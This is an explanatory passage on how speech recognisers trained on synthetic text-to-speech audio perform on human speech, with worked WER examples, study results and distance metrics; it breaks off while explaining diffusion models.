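# The gap between synthetic and human speech in training and testing speech models

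## How speech models are trained on synthetic audio and used on human speech

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, or recognisers, turn spoken audio into text. Text-to-speech (TTS) systems turn text into spoken audio, known as synthetic speech. Developers often train recognisers on synthetic speech, which they produce by running a large body of text through a TTS system. When these recognisers are then used on human speech, meaning audio recorded from people, they tend to make more errors than recognisers trained on human recordings, a loss of accuracy called the synthetic-to-real gap.

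### From sound to text

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, and a computer stores that signal as a waveform, a list of numbers called samples. Microphone recordings often have 16,000 samples per second and telephone recordings 8,000. A rate of 8,000 is enough for telephones because phone networks transmit only frequencies below 4,000 hertz, and capturing a frequency takes two samples per cycle, according to the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*.

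Many recognisers do not work on the waveform directly. Software first cuts it into overlapping windows 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each window contains at each frequency. It then pools the frequencies into perhaps 80 or 128 bands spaced along the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by using fine steps for low frequencies and coarse steps for high ones. A frequency of *f* hertz corresponds to

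m = 1127 × ln(1 + f/700)

mels. The lowest 1,000 hertz therefore span about 1,000 mels, while the whole stretch from 4,000 to 8,000 hertz spans only about 700. Finally the software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. Set side by side, these columns of numbers form a mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency up the other.

A spectrogram shows all the sound that reached the microphone. A vowel appears as bands of energy, but echoes in a kitchen and noise from a passing car also add energy, and nothing marks which energy came from the speaker. A recogniser has to learn from its training recordings how to distinguish speech from other sound.

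*Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used recogniser, turns a spectrogram into words. Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, or 3,000 spectrogram columns. Its first layers shorten these to 1,500, and an encoder network converts them into vectors that represent the sound in context. A decoder network then writes the transcript piece by piece, at each step computing a probability for every possible next piece given the audio and the text so far. Training adjusts the networks so that the correct piece becomes more probable. This requires recordings paired with transcripts, and OpenAI used 680,000 hours of them for the second version of Whisper. Synthetic speech already has a transcript because it is generated from text.

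Developers also train speech-language models on synthetic speech. These are language models that take speech as input. An encoder first turns the waveform into tokens or vectors, which the model can process much as it processes text. Some of these models also answer in speech, and *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for those. A cascade does a similar job with separate parts. A speech recogniser passes a transcript to a text-only language model, which never receives the speaker's pitch or tone of voice.

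### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, using the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N words in the correct transcript,

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N.

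Suppose someone says "please send the report to Anna tonight" and the recogniser returns "please send a report Anna late tonight":

| Spoken | please | send | the | report | to | Anna | – | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | please | send | a | report | – | Anna | late | tonight |
| Error | | | substitution | | deletion | | insertion | |

Three errors in seven spoken words make a word error rate (WER) of 42.9%. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a recorded phone call in which a 13-word utterance was transcribed with ten errors, including "stores" for "upstairs", for a WER of 76.9%.

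Word error rate (WER) can exceed 100% because it divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, and a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If a caller says "yes" and the transcript reads "yet this", there is one substitution and one insertion for one spoken word, so the WER is 200%.

A known weakness of word error rate (WER) is that it counts a wrong "of" as much as a wrong "Tuesday". Researchers also usually standardize the model's transcript and the reference transcript before scoring, for instance by removing "um" or unifying British and American spelling, so WERs from papers with different rules are not strictly comparable.

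Many of the published figures come from LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobooks read by volunteers. LibriSpeech splits its speakers into an easier half, "clean", and a harder half, "other", based on how well an existing recogniser transcribed them.

### From text to sound

A conventional text-to-speech (TTS) system works in stages. It first converts spelling into phonemes, the units of pronunciation, so "noon" becomes an N, a long "oo" and another N. Most of these pronunciations come from a pronouncing dictionary.

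Text doesn't fully specify how a sentence should sound. People can say "See you at noon" briskly or wearily, stressing "you" or "noon", and every version is correct. The text-to-speech system has to choose one prosody, or pattern of pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm. *FastSpeech 2* (2020) describes an influential method that uses separate small networks to predict each phoneme's duration, pitch and energy. These networks learn from values in human recordings, and the system uses their predictions when it generates speech.

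In *On the Effect of Purely Synthetic Training Data*, Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2024) built a related system that predicts only the durations separately. Its spectrogram has one column every 12.5 milliseconds, so a vowel predicted to last 100 milliseconds takes up eight columns. Another network, which also receives a code for the speaker, fills those columns with energies to produce a mel spectrogram.

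The last stage, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a waveform. A mel spectrogram records how much energy each band holds but not how the individual sound waves line up, so the vocoder has to reconstruct the missing detail. Hilmes and colleagues tested how much harm this step does by converting human recordings into spectrograms and back again with a crude vocoder, then training a neural recogniser on the output. The recogniser's WER on clean LibriSpeech speakers was 7.6%, against 7.5% after training on the untouched recordings. For that recogniser, at least, most of the harm in synthetic speech must arise before the vocoder.

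### Copying a voice, or describing one

Early text-to-speech systems produced a single voice because developers trained them on hundreds of hours of one person's studio recordings. Developers now train a system on thousands of speakers, then give it about three seconds of a new speaker's voice. The system can then synthesise new sentences in that voice, which is called voice cloning. *Text-to-Speech* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains this method using a Microsoft system called VALL-E.

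VALL-E depends on a codec, a program that compresses audio into discrete codes and expands them again. The codec reduces 24,000 numbers per second to 75 steps per second and describes each step with eight codes. The first code identifies the nearest match in a list of 1,024 stored vectors. Each later code identifies a vector that approximates the remaining error, and the sum of the eight vectors closely approximates the original. Because speech is now a sequence of symbols, a language model can continue it the way it continues text. VALL-E receives the codes and transcript of the three-second sample, along with the new sentence, and generates the codes that should come next. These tend to stay in the same voice because a change of speaker would be unlikely. The codec then expands them into a waveform.

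VALL-E has no separate stage for predicting pitch or duration, but other recent designs do. For example, the system in *An Ultra-Low Latency, End-to-End Streaming Speech Synthesis Architecture via Block-Wise Generation* (2026) predicts duration, pitch and energy with modified FastSpeech 2 predictors, then uses their output to produce codec codes instead of a spectrogram.

Alibaba's Qwen Team trained Qwen3-TTS, an openly available family of models, on more than 5 million hours of speech in 10 languages, according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice by continuation, as VALL-E does, or from a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a voice and needs no transcript. One variant creates a voice from a written description, without a recording. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026)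 used that variant to re-create a set of bank calls, writing a description of each caller and agent from details such as gender.

The Qwen Team states that continuation preserves prosody better than a speaker embedding. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on audiobooks, meetings, acted emotional dialogue and air-traffic radio, taking the voice from one utterance and the text from another. Continuation copied the timbre of clean recordings more closely, but speaker embeddings came closer to the real speaker's prosody on all four kinds of speech. Both claims may hold, since continuation could copy the sample's rhythm faithfully and still miss the rhythm the speaker would use for a different sentence.

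Continuation can also fail when the sample's transcript contains a mistake. When Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word in a three-word transcript, 65% of the generated clips were suspiciously long, which suggests repeated or invented words. The share fell below 20% for transcripts longer than eight words. Their length check overcounts these failures, but if a developer clones thousands of short clips with automatic transcripts, some of the generated audio probably still won't match its text.

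A small panel of three listeners heard pairs of clips from the meetings, one human and one cloned, and tried to pick the human one. They mistook the Qwen3-TTS clone for the human clip in 27.0% of rounds with continuation and 35.6% with speaker embeddings, where guessing would give 50%. None of the three other systems got above 9%. Afterwards, all three listeners mentioned that only the human recordings had background sounds and that the clones' speaking rate was too steady. Two also noticed that the clones lacked breathing and microphone noise. The missing background is probably not inherent in cloning, since VALL-E's developers reported that their system could preserve the acoustic surroundings of a sample.

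### Distribution shift

What those listeners noticed matters for training, because a recogniser trained only on such clips has no examples of the features the clips lack. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Accent is a familiar example in speech. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a recogniser trained only on adults who speak a standard dialect can have great difficulty with children or with speakers of a regional dialect.

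They also list rough word error rates (WERs) for the better systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clean LibriSpeech, 11% on recorded meetings, 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. An interview differs from an audiobook in more than dialect, so we can't tell from these numbers what causes the differences in error rate. But they show roughly how much WER can vary between kinds of recordings, so a WER means little without a description of the recordings used to measure it.

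Synthetic training audio is often of better quality than the human speech a model is later used on. Labrak and colleagues scored their bank calls with a program that estimates how natural listeners would find a recording, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human calls scored 2.08 and the unprocessed synthetic versions 4.36, so the synthetic versions were a poor sample of real phone audio.

### Why developers use synthetic speech anyway

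The most obvious reason to train speech models on synthetic audio is cost. Collecting human speech requires finding speakers, recording them and having people transcribe the recordings, whereas a text-to-speech (TTS) system can produce audio for any text on demand.

The law matters as much in banking and healthcare, where calls contain names and financial details. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies may store and reuse these calls, and Labrak and colleagues note that a voice recording may itself qualify as biometric data. Generating voices from written descriptions avoids exposing any customer, but cloning customers' voices would not, because each clone starts from a customer's recording.

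Synthetic speech can also supply words that people rarely say. The name of a new drug may not occur in a hospital's recordings, but a developer can write fifty sentences that contain it and have fifty voices read them. The TTS system must pronounce the name correctly, though. When a word was missing from the dictionary that Hilmes and colleagues used, a program predicted its phonemes, and a wrong prediction would train a recogniser on the wrong pronunciation.

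Many languages have little transcribed speech. FLEURS, a multilingual collection, has about 12 hours per language, and Jurafsky and Martin give a WER of 50% for Bengali on it. Researchers commonly add synthetic speech for such languages. But a TTS system needs recordings of the language too, so the languages with the most to gain from synthetic speech are likely to have the weakest TTS. Qwen3-TTS covers 10 languages, while Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, covers 133.

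### Three situations to keep apart

In *synthetic-only training*, the model learns only from synthetic speech. Hilmes and colleagues trained a TTS system on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, had it read the same texts back, and trained recognisers on only the synthetic audio. Their neural recogniser had a WER of 7.5% on clean human speech when trained on human speech and 14.1% when trained on synthetic speech. The WER ratio (the WER after synthetic-only training divided by the WER after training on human speech) was therefore about 1.9. A developer who already has the human recordings has no reason to build a product this way, but the set-up is useful because no other training data can compensate for what the synthetic speech lacks.

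Practical systems are more often trained on human speech with synthetic speech added. Labrak and colleagues adapted a recogniser to banking with 54 hours of human calls and got a WER of 8.68%. Adding the full synthetic set left the WER almost unchanged at 8.74%, but adding the same set with simulated room echo lowered it to 8.01%. The synthetic calls repeated sentences from the human calls, so the experiment did not test whether new vocabulary would help.

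*Synthetic test recordings* may be used even when a model was not trained on synthetic speech. A developer testing a speech model on several thousand written questions can have a TTS system read them aloud, which is cheaper than hiring people. The score then measures how well the model handles that system's voices. It may be too high, because clear speech without background noise is the easiest kind to recognise. It may also be too low if the TTS system skips or repeats a word, because the recording no longer matches its text and a recogniser that transcribes the audio exactly as spoken is marked down.

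## How the gap is measured and how large it is

To measure the synthetic-to-real gap, researchers train the same recogniser twice, once on human speech and once on synthetic speech, and compare how many errors the two versions make on new human recordings. In experiments from 2022 to 2026, the version trained on synthetic speech made 1.1 to 9.4 times as many errors as the version trained on human speech, depending on the text-to-speech system, the type of recogniser and the recogniser's earlier training.

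### The replacement experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Take a collection of human recordings with transcripts.
2. Have a TTS system read the transcripts aloud, which gives a synthetic copy of the collection with the same words.
3. Train one recogniser on the copies and an identical one on the originals.
4. Test both on human recordings from outside the collection.

Because the synthetic and human speech contain the same words, any difference in word error rate (WER) must come from the sound. *Evaluating and reducing the distance between synthetic and real speech distributions* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2022) expresses the result as a ratio, the WER of a model trained on synthetic speech divided by the WER of one trained on human speech. A ratio of 1 would mean that the synthetic copies were as useful for training as the originals.

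The test recordings have to be human, because a recogniser trained on synthetic speech does very well on other synthetic speech. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), for example, a recogniser trained on synthetic children's voices had a word error rate of 2.1% on other synthetic clips and 16.4% on real children's speech.

Training on human speech and testing on synthetic speech would not measure the gap either. *Evaluating Speech Synthesis by Training Recognizers on Synthetic Speech* (2023) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a program learns to sort points into two classes. The real points are widely scattered, while the synthetic points form two tight clusters far apart. A dividing line learned from the real points separates the clusters perfectly, and it would still do so if the clusters lay where real points almost never occur.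 A perfect score therefore doesn't show how similar the two sets are. It is better to learn the line from the synthetic points and test it on the real ones. Many different lines separate the clusters, and some misclassify more real points than others. The more the two sets differ, the more errors such a line can make.

### A worked example

Bataev, Korostik and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on LibriSpeech without producing any audio in *Text-only domain adaptation for end-to-end ASR*. FastPitch, a generator trained on 468 hours of human audiobook recordings, turned the LibriSpeech transcripts into mel spectrograms in randomly chosen voices, and the recogniser trained directly on these. On the harder "other" test speakers, the recogniser had a WER of 45.5%, against 6.6% for an identical recogniser trained on human speech, giving a WER ratio of 6.9.

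Generators like FastPitch produce blurry spectrograms, so the team added an enhancer, a second network that fills in fine detail. They trained it against a third network, which was trained to distinguish enhanced spectrograms from those of human speech. With the enhancer, the WER fell to 22.1% and the ratio to 3.3.

The team also trained a weaker generator on only 45 hours of human speech:

| Training data for the recogniser | WER, harder speakers | WER ratio |
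|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 6.6% | 1.0 |
| Spectrograms, generator trained on 468 hours | 45.5% | 6.9 |
| The same, with enhancer | 22.1% | 3.3 |
| Spectrograms, generator trained on 45 hours | 61.8% | 9.4 |
| The same, with vocoder | 46.2% | 7.0 |
| The same, with enhancer | 40.8% | 6.2 |

Even an ordinary vocoder helped. Turning the blurry spectrograms into audio and computing new spectrograms from that audio lowered the WER from 61.8% to 46.2%, presumably because the vocoder supplied some of the missing texture. A vocoder made almost no difference in the test by Hilmes and colleagues, but they started from spectrograms of human speech, which had no missing texture to restore.

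The ratio also depends on how good the human-trained recogniser is, so it is hard to interpret without the two WERs. With the enhancer, training on synthetic speech instead of human speech raised the WER of Bataev's recogniser by 15.5 percentage points on the harder speakers. The WER of one of Hilmes's recognisers rose more, from 18.9% to 37.6%, but its ratio was only 2.0 because its WER with human training was higher than Bataev's.

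### Differences between types of recogniser

Hilmes and colleagues trained three types of recogniser on the same synthetic speech. The oldest type, a Gaussian-mixture hidden Markov model, treats speech as a chain of short sound states and describes the typical spectrum of each state with a set of bell curves. A hybrid recogniser keeps the chain but uses a neural network to identify the states. An attention encoder-decoder, the general design Whisper uses, learns sounds, timing and word order together in one network.

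On LibriSpeech's harder speakers, training on synthetic instead of human speech raised the WER of the Gaussian-mixture recogniser from 25.9% to 32.2%, a ratio of 1.2. The hybrid's WER rose from 15.0% to 26.2% (1.7) and the attention model's from 18.9% to 37.6% (2.0). The attention model was clearly better than the Gaussian-mixture recogniser when trained on human speech, but worse when trained on synthetic speech.

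The comparison is not quite even, because the two older types used a separate language model, which can correct some misrecognised words, and the attention model did not. But a further test suggests that the attention model really is more sensitive to speech timing. When Hilmes and colleagues gave the TTS system the phoneme durations from the human recordings instead of its own predictions, the attention model's WER dropped from 37.6% to 31.8%. The Gaussian-mixture recogniser stayed at 32.2%, and the hybrid got slightly worse.

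The attention model was also the most sensitive to text outside the TTS system's training data. In the experiments above, the TTS system read sentences it had been trained on. When it read a similar amount of new text instead, the attention model's WER rose to 43.8%, while the WER of the other two types rose by less than one point.

In an earlier study from the same university, *Comparing the Benefit of Synthetic Training Data*, Rossenbach, Zeineldeen and colleagues (2021) tested adding synthetic speech to human speech instead of replacing it. They started with 100 hours of human speech from LibriSpeech and added about 300 hours of synthetic speech made from the transcripts of another part of the collection. Of the four types of recogniser they tested, only the attention model improved noticeably. Without a separate language model, its WER on the harder test speakers fell from 22.6% to 20.3%.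 The WER of a hybrid recogniser stayed at 10.0%, and that of the other two types changed by 0.1 points.

The team also added the human recordings of the same extra transcripts, which lowered the attention model's WER on the harder speakers to 15.3%. Synthetic speech gave about a third of the improvement that human recordings gave on these speakers. On the clean speakers it gave about two thirds, lowering WER from 8.2% to 5.9%, compared with 4.8% for human recordings.

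Rossenbach and colleagues concluded that their TTS system, trained on the same 100 hours, could not produce a greater variety of sounds than those hours contained. They think the extra sentences mainly helped the attention mechanism, which matches stretches of audio to pieces of text. In other experiments, attention models did not improve when the synthetic speech repeated sentences they already had. This would explain why the same type of recogniser can gain the most when developers add synthetic speech and lose the most when they replace real speech with it.

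### Results from 2026

The Aachen recognisers were trained from scratch on speech from TTS systems that are now old. Developers today often start with a recogniser already trained on a lot of human speech and adapt it to a new use. The replacement experiment then compares two ways of adapting it, and the ratio is often lower because both versions share the earlier training.

The word error rate (WER) after training on synthetic speech can still be several times the WER after training on human speech. In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) adapted a recogniser from audiobooks to bank calls. The recogniser, a speech encoder joined to a small language model, had a WER of 66.4% on the calls before adaptation. Adapting it with 54 hours of human calls lowered this to 10.3%. The team then synthesised the same transcripts with Qwen3-TTS, added recorded room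 echo, and used the same standard training method. This gave a WER of 36.7%, 3.6 times the result with human calls.

Most of the extra errors were insertions, meaning that a language model output words nobody had said. This is a different problem from mishearing speech. The synthetic-trained version inserted 24.8 words for every 100 spoken, against 3.0 for the human-trained version. Without insertions, the ratio between the two versions' error rates would have been only about 1.6.

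In *Understanding Frechet Speech Distance for Synthetic Speech Quality Evaluation*, Kim, Agarwal and Cerina (2026) got much lower ratios with Whisper-tiny, the smallest Whisper model. They adapted the model with either 100 hours of LibriSpeech or synthetic copies from four openly available TTS systems. With XTTS, the best of the four for this purpose, the ratio was 1.2 on clean speakers and 1.1 on harder speakers.

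A ratio of 1.1 sounds as if the gap had almost closed, but Whisper-tiny had a WER of 18.4% on the harder speakers before any adaptation. Human speech improved this slightly to 17.8%, and the XTTS copies made it worse, at 20.0%. When a recogniser starts out well trained, it helps to ask how much of the improvement from human speech the synthetic speech also achieved:

| Study and test speech | WER before | After human speech | After synthetic speech | WER ratio | Share of improvement |
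|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, bank calls | 66.4% | 10.3% | 36.7% | 3.6 | 53% |
| Kim and colleagues, clean audiobooks | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 1.2 | 51% |
| Kim and colleagues, harder audiobooks | 18.4% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 1.1 | none |
| Bataev and colleagues, newspaper text | 7.2% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.2 | 83% |

By this measure, the bank calls and the clean audiobooks come out almost the same, although their ratios are 3.6 and 1.2.

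The last row comes from the 2023 spectrogram study, in which the team adapted a recogniser already trained on LibriSpeech to sentences from the Wall Street Journal, read aloud in conditions similar to LibriSpeech's. The recogniser needed new words more than new sounds, and synthetic speech supplied those words nearly as well as human recordings did. The same general method had given a ratio of at least 3.3 when the recogniser was trained only on synthetic speech.

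Labrak and colleagues used the same bank calls as Kumar's team but never trained on synthetic speech alone. Their most synthetic mixture, with 10% human speech and no added echo, gave a WER of 11.0%, which is 1.3 times the 8.7% from human speech only. The recogniser's WER was 10.9% before adaptation, so this mixture did not improve it.

For children's speech, a recogniser had a WER of 16.4% when trained only on synthetic speech and 8.8% when trained on human recordings, a ratio of 1.9. Newer TTS systems have not removed the gap in these results. It is hard to say how much they have narrowed it, because no study here repeats an older experiment with only the TTS system changed.

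The gap appears in emotion recognition as well as transcription. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) reports that models trained on synthetic speech generalised poorly to human speech, and that models trained on human speech performed much worse on synthetic speech. The researchers had discarded synthetic clips in which the emotion was not clear enough, which may have made the remaining clips more uniform than human speech and widened the gap.

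### Rating a text-to-speech system by the recogniser it trains

The replacement experiment can also rank TTS systems. If two systems read the same transcripts, the one whose recogniser makes fewer errors on human speech has produced the better training data. This is slower than computing a score from the audio alone, because each system needs its own synthetic collection and its own recogniser.

Rossenbach, Schlüter and Sakti (2024), in *On the Problem of Text-To-Speech Model Selection for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether two common scores could predict how well a TTS system's output would train a recogniser. They built five TTS systems that differed mainly in the decoder, the network that produces the spectrogram, and trained a recogniser on the output of each. The first score was a program's estimate, from 1 to 5, of how natural listeners would find a clip. The second measured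 intelligibility as the WER of an existing recogniser on the synthetic clips.

| Decoder | Estimated naturalness | WER on the synthetic clips | WER on harder human speakers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one step at a time | 3.08 | 2.5% | 28.4% |
| Grad-TTS (diffusion) | 2.47 | 15.1% | 30.0% |
| Recurrent, all at once | 2.87 | 1.7% | 30.5% |
| Transformer | 2.74 | 1.6% | 33.7% |
| Glow-TTS (flow) | 3.33 | 10.8% | 34.9% |
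| Human recordings | 4.06 | 1.6% | 14.9% |

Neither the program's naturalness score nor ease of transcription predicted how well a system's speech would train a recogniser. Glow-TTS scored highest for naturalness among the synthetic systems but trained the worst recogniser. Grad-TTS scored lowest and was the hardest to transcribe, but it trained the second-best. The Transformer's clips were as easy to transcribe as human recordings, but they trained the second-worst. Its spectrograms were smooth and lacked detail at high frequencies, much like the blurry ones that Bataev's enhancer repaired.

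High intelligibility may be a bad sign in synthetic training data. A synthesiser that pronounces every sentence in the same careful way will score well, but a recogniser trained on its output gets no examples of careless speech.

The ranking can also depend on the text. Rossenbach and colleagues had each system read its own training sentences in the original speakers' voices, then the same sentences in shuffled voices, and finally new sentences. For the best system, the recogniser's WER on the harder speakers rose from 26.3% to 27.1% and then to 28.4%. For Glow-TTS, it rose from 31.0% to 34.9%. An experiment that only re-creates a TTS system's training data will therefore make some systems look better than they would be on new text, which is what developers want in practice. Even with the original sentences and voices, the WER was far above the 14.9% from human recordings.

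### The distance between two sets of recordings

A WER ratio measures the size of the gap but does not explain it. To find reasons for the gap, researchers measure a property such as pitch in every human and synthetic recording and compare the two sets of values. They need to compare the spread of the values as well as the average, because a TTS system can match the average human speaking rate and still never produce fast or slow speech.

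The 2-Wasserstein distance compares whole sets of values. For two sets of *n* recordings, sort each set of values from lowest to highest and pair them off, lowest with lowest and so on. If x₁ … xₙ are the sorted human values and y₁ … yₙ the sorted synthetic ones,

W₂ = √[ ((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²) / n ].

Suppose four people speak at 2, 4, 5 and 7 syllables per second, and four synthetic clips have rates of 4, 4, 5 and 5. Both sets average 4.5. Paired from slowest to fastest, the rates differ by 2, 0, 0 and 2, so W₂ = √(8/4), or about 1.4 syllables per second. W₂ is 0 only if the two sets of values are identical.

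Sorting discards the link between a value and its sentence. If the synthetic clips also ran at 2, 4, 5 and 7 syllables per second, the distance would be 0 even if the TTS system rushed a sentence that a person read slowly. Measuring each property separately also misses unnatural combinations, such as a whisper with the pitch pattern of a shout.

In their 2022 study, Minixhofer and colleagues applied this distance to pitch, loudness, speaking rate, and estimates of echo and noise, after putting them on a common scale. They compared the speakers' voices using a related distance between speaker embeddings. They trained a version of FastSpeech 2 on half the recordings of 684 audiobook readers and used it to generate ten hours of speech for these readers. A recogniser trained on this speech had a WER of 48.6%, against 13.3% for one trained on human recordings, a ratio of about 3.7.

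To shrink the distances, the team then gave the TTS system target values for each sentence, drawn from each speaker's typical range, and added simulated echo and noise to the output. The distance for pitch fell from 0.57 to 0.02, for loudness from 1.97 to 0.08 and for echo from 1.58 to 0.05. But the WER ratio fell only to 3.3, so nearly all of the gap remained.

One likely reason is that the team used a single value per recording for these properties. An average pitch does not describe how pitch moves within a sentence, or how a speaker slurs one word into the next. Some of the properties may also matter little for recognition. When the researchers supplied the true values from the human recordings, the distance for loudness was 0.81, ten times as large as in their best practical system, but the ratio was slightly better, at 3.2.

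### The Text-to-Speech Distribution Score

The same group later combined such distances into one number. Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2024), in *TTSDS*, introduced the Text-to-Speech Distribution Score, which covers five factors: prosody, speaker identity, intelligibility, acoustic environment and a general comparison of the audio. Each factor uses two or three measurements. For each measurement, the program calculates the distance from the synthetic speech to the nearest set of human recordings (W_real) and to the nearest set of noise recordings (W_noise). The score is

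100 × W_noise / (W_real + W_noise).

If the synthetic clips in the example above were 1.4 away from human speech and 12.6 away from noise, they would score 100 × 12.6/14 = 90. A score above 50 means the clips are closer to human speech than to noise. The program averages the scores within each factor and then averages the factor scores.

Synthetic speech gets a high intelligibility score when it is about as hard to transcribe as human speech of the same kind, so a lower WER does not always mean a higher score. This avoids one of the problems with ordinary intelligibility scores. For example, recognisers make many errors on real children's speech, so they should make many on synthetic children's speech too.

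The group tested its score on 35 TTS systems from 2008 to 2024. Across three collections of systems, the rank correlation between the score and listeners' judgements ranged from 0.60 to 0.83, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly.

Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, revised the measurements and tested 20 voice-cloning systems on clean audiobooks, noisier audiobooks, YouTube videos and children's conversations. Two hundred listeners gave more than 11,000 ratings. The new score's correlation with these ratings averaged 0.67, and it was the only one of the 16 measures whose correlation never fell below 0.50. UTMOS, the program that Labrak's team used to estimate naturalness, correlated with listeners' naturalness ratings at 0.51 on clean audiobooks but −0.12 on YouTube speech. Its scores for telephone calls may therefore be unreliable.

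TTSDS2 scores are easy to misread because even unnatural speech scores high. Human recordings averaged 93.2 and the best synthetic speech scored 91.8, but the system that listeners rated lowest for naturalness, at 2.0 out of 5, still scored 84.8. The noise recordings in TTSDS2 are random noise and constant signals, and almost any speech is closer to human speech than to those.

TTSDS2 also has limitations that matter for training data. It can miss clips in which the TTS system did not say the words in its text, so the group separately publishes the number of clips with a high WER. It no longer includes the acoustic environment, although in the group's 2022 study adding echo and noise lowered the WER ratio more than any other change. The group validated the score against listeners but did not test whether it predicts how well a recogniser will learn from the speech.

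### Closeness and variety

Kim and colleagues compared the Fréchet Speech Distance with the results of training. This distance applies the Wasserstein idea to embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents each recording. It compares the average and spread of the embeddings for synthetic and human speech. With embeddings from a speech network called WavLM, ranking the four TTS systems by this distance gave the same order as ranking them by the WER of recognisers trained on their speech, for both clean and harder speakers.

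Listeners ranked the four systems differently for naturalness than the systems ranked as sources of training data. VITS, which had only one voice, was rated the most natural (4.25 out of 5) but came third as a source of training data. YourTTS, which copied many voices, was rated 3.75 and came second. A recogniser has to handle many speakers, so having only one voice is a weakness in training data, but a listener who hears one clip at a time can't notice it.

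Only four systems were compared, and two of them had a single voice, so the distance may have mostly reflected the number of voices. It also depends heavily on the network that produces the embeddings. Adding more noise to human recordings did not always increase the distance when the embeddings came from Whisper. The formula assumes that the embeddings follow a multidimensional bell curve, but those the team tested did not. The team also tried an alternative without that assumption, but it too gave inconsistent results with some networks.

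Labrak and colleagues found that the voices in their synthetic bank calls differed more from one another than those in the human calls. Their TTS system had created a new voice for each speaker in each conversation. Yet replacing large parts of the human speech with these synthetic calls raised the WER. A set of recordings can contain many different voices and still lack the echoes, phone-line distortion and hesitations of real calls.

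The same team measured how well the recogniser's internal layers separated human from synthetic speech, and tried to make the two harder to separate. Doing so did not reliably make the synthetic speech better training data. Changing the speed of the synthetic clips was among the most effective ways to reduce the difference in the early layers, but it raised the WER by 0.15 points in a half-human, half-synthetic mixture. Shifting the pitch lowered the WER by 0.23 points.

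*Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026), a study on recognising stuttered Mandarin speech, measures closeness and variety separately. It uses the Fréchet distance to measure how close synthetic speech is to human recordings. It measures variety by how much more widely the embeddings spread when synthetic clips are added to the human training set. Both TTS systems in the study added variety, but MaskGCT's speech overlapped much more with human stuttering than the other system's.

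## Why synthetic speech varies too little

People say the same sentence in many different ways, but a text-to-speech (TTS) system often learns to produce something close to the average. An average reading is clear and can sound natural, but a speech recogniser trained only on such readings gets few examples of hurried, drawn-out or mumbled speech. Some newer systems pick one possible reading at random instead of averaging. With enough training data, this makes their speech much more useful for training recognisers, though still less useful than human speech.

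### One text, many valid recordings

A text can be read aloud correctly in many ways, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. A TTS system usually learns from only one recording of each sentence, but from thousands of similar phrases that different people spoke at different pitches and speeds. The text explains only some of those differences. The rest depend on the speaker's mood, the situation and chance, which the system has no information about.

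What the system does with the unexplained part depends on its loss function, the formula that scores its output during training. Training adjusts the network to make the loss as small as possible. A common choice is the squared error,

L = E[ ‖x − f(c)‖² ],

where x is the spectrogram of a human recording, c is the text and the speaker's identity, f(c) is the spectrogram the network produces, and E means the average over the training data.

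Suppose that half the speakers in the training data say a certain word at a pitch of 100 hertz and half say it at 200, and nothing in c tells the two groups apart. If the network predicts a pitch of g, its average squared error is

½(100 − g)² + ½(200 − g)² = (g − 150)² + 2,500.

The average squared error is smallest when the network's prediction, g, is 150, which is the mean of the human pitches but a pitch that nobody used. The remaining error of 2,500 is the variance of the human pitches, which the network cannot reduce. The network will therefore predict 150 every time, so the synthetic pitches have no spread.

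*Using generative modelling to produce varied intonation for speech synthesis* (2019) explains that minimising the squared error amounts to fitting a bell curve of fixed width to the data. The system then outputs only the centre of the curve, which makes the prosody flatter and duller, an effect usually called oversmoothing.

Averaging also blurs spectrograms. If the burst of a T comes slightly earlier in one recording than in another, the average contains two weak bursts. The hiss of an S has a different fine texture each time, and averaging smooths that texture out. This is probably why the enhancer in Bataev's experiments, which restored fine detail, helped the recogniser so much.

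### Drawing one reading at random

A diffusion model avoids the average by learning to remove noise. During training, software takes a human spectrogram x₀ and adds random noise in many small steps:

xₙ = √(1 − βₙ) · xₙ₋₁ + √βₙ · noise,

where βₙ sets how much noise step n adds. After the last step almost nothing of the speech remains. A network, written ε_θ, receives a noisy spectrogram, the step number and the text and speaker, and estimates the noise ε. Its loss is

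L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(xₙ, n, c)‖² ].

To generate speech, the system starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time.

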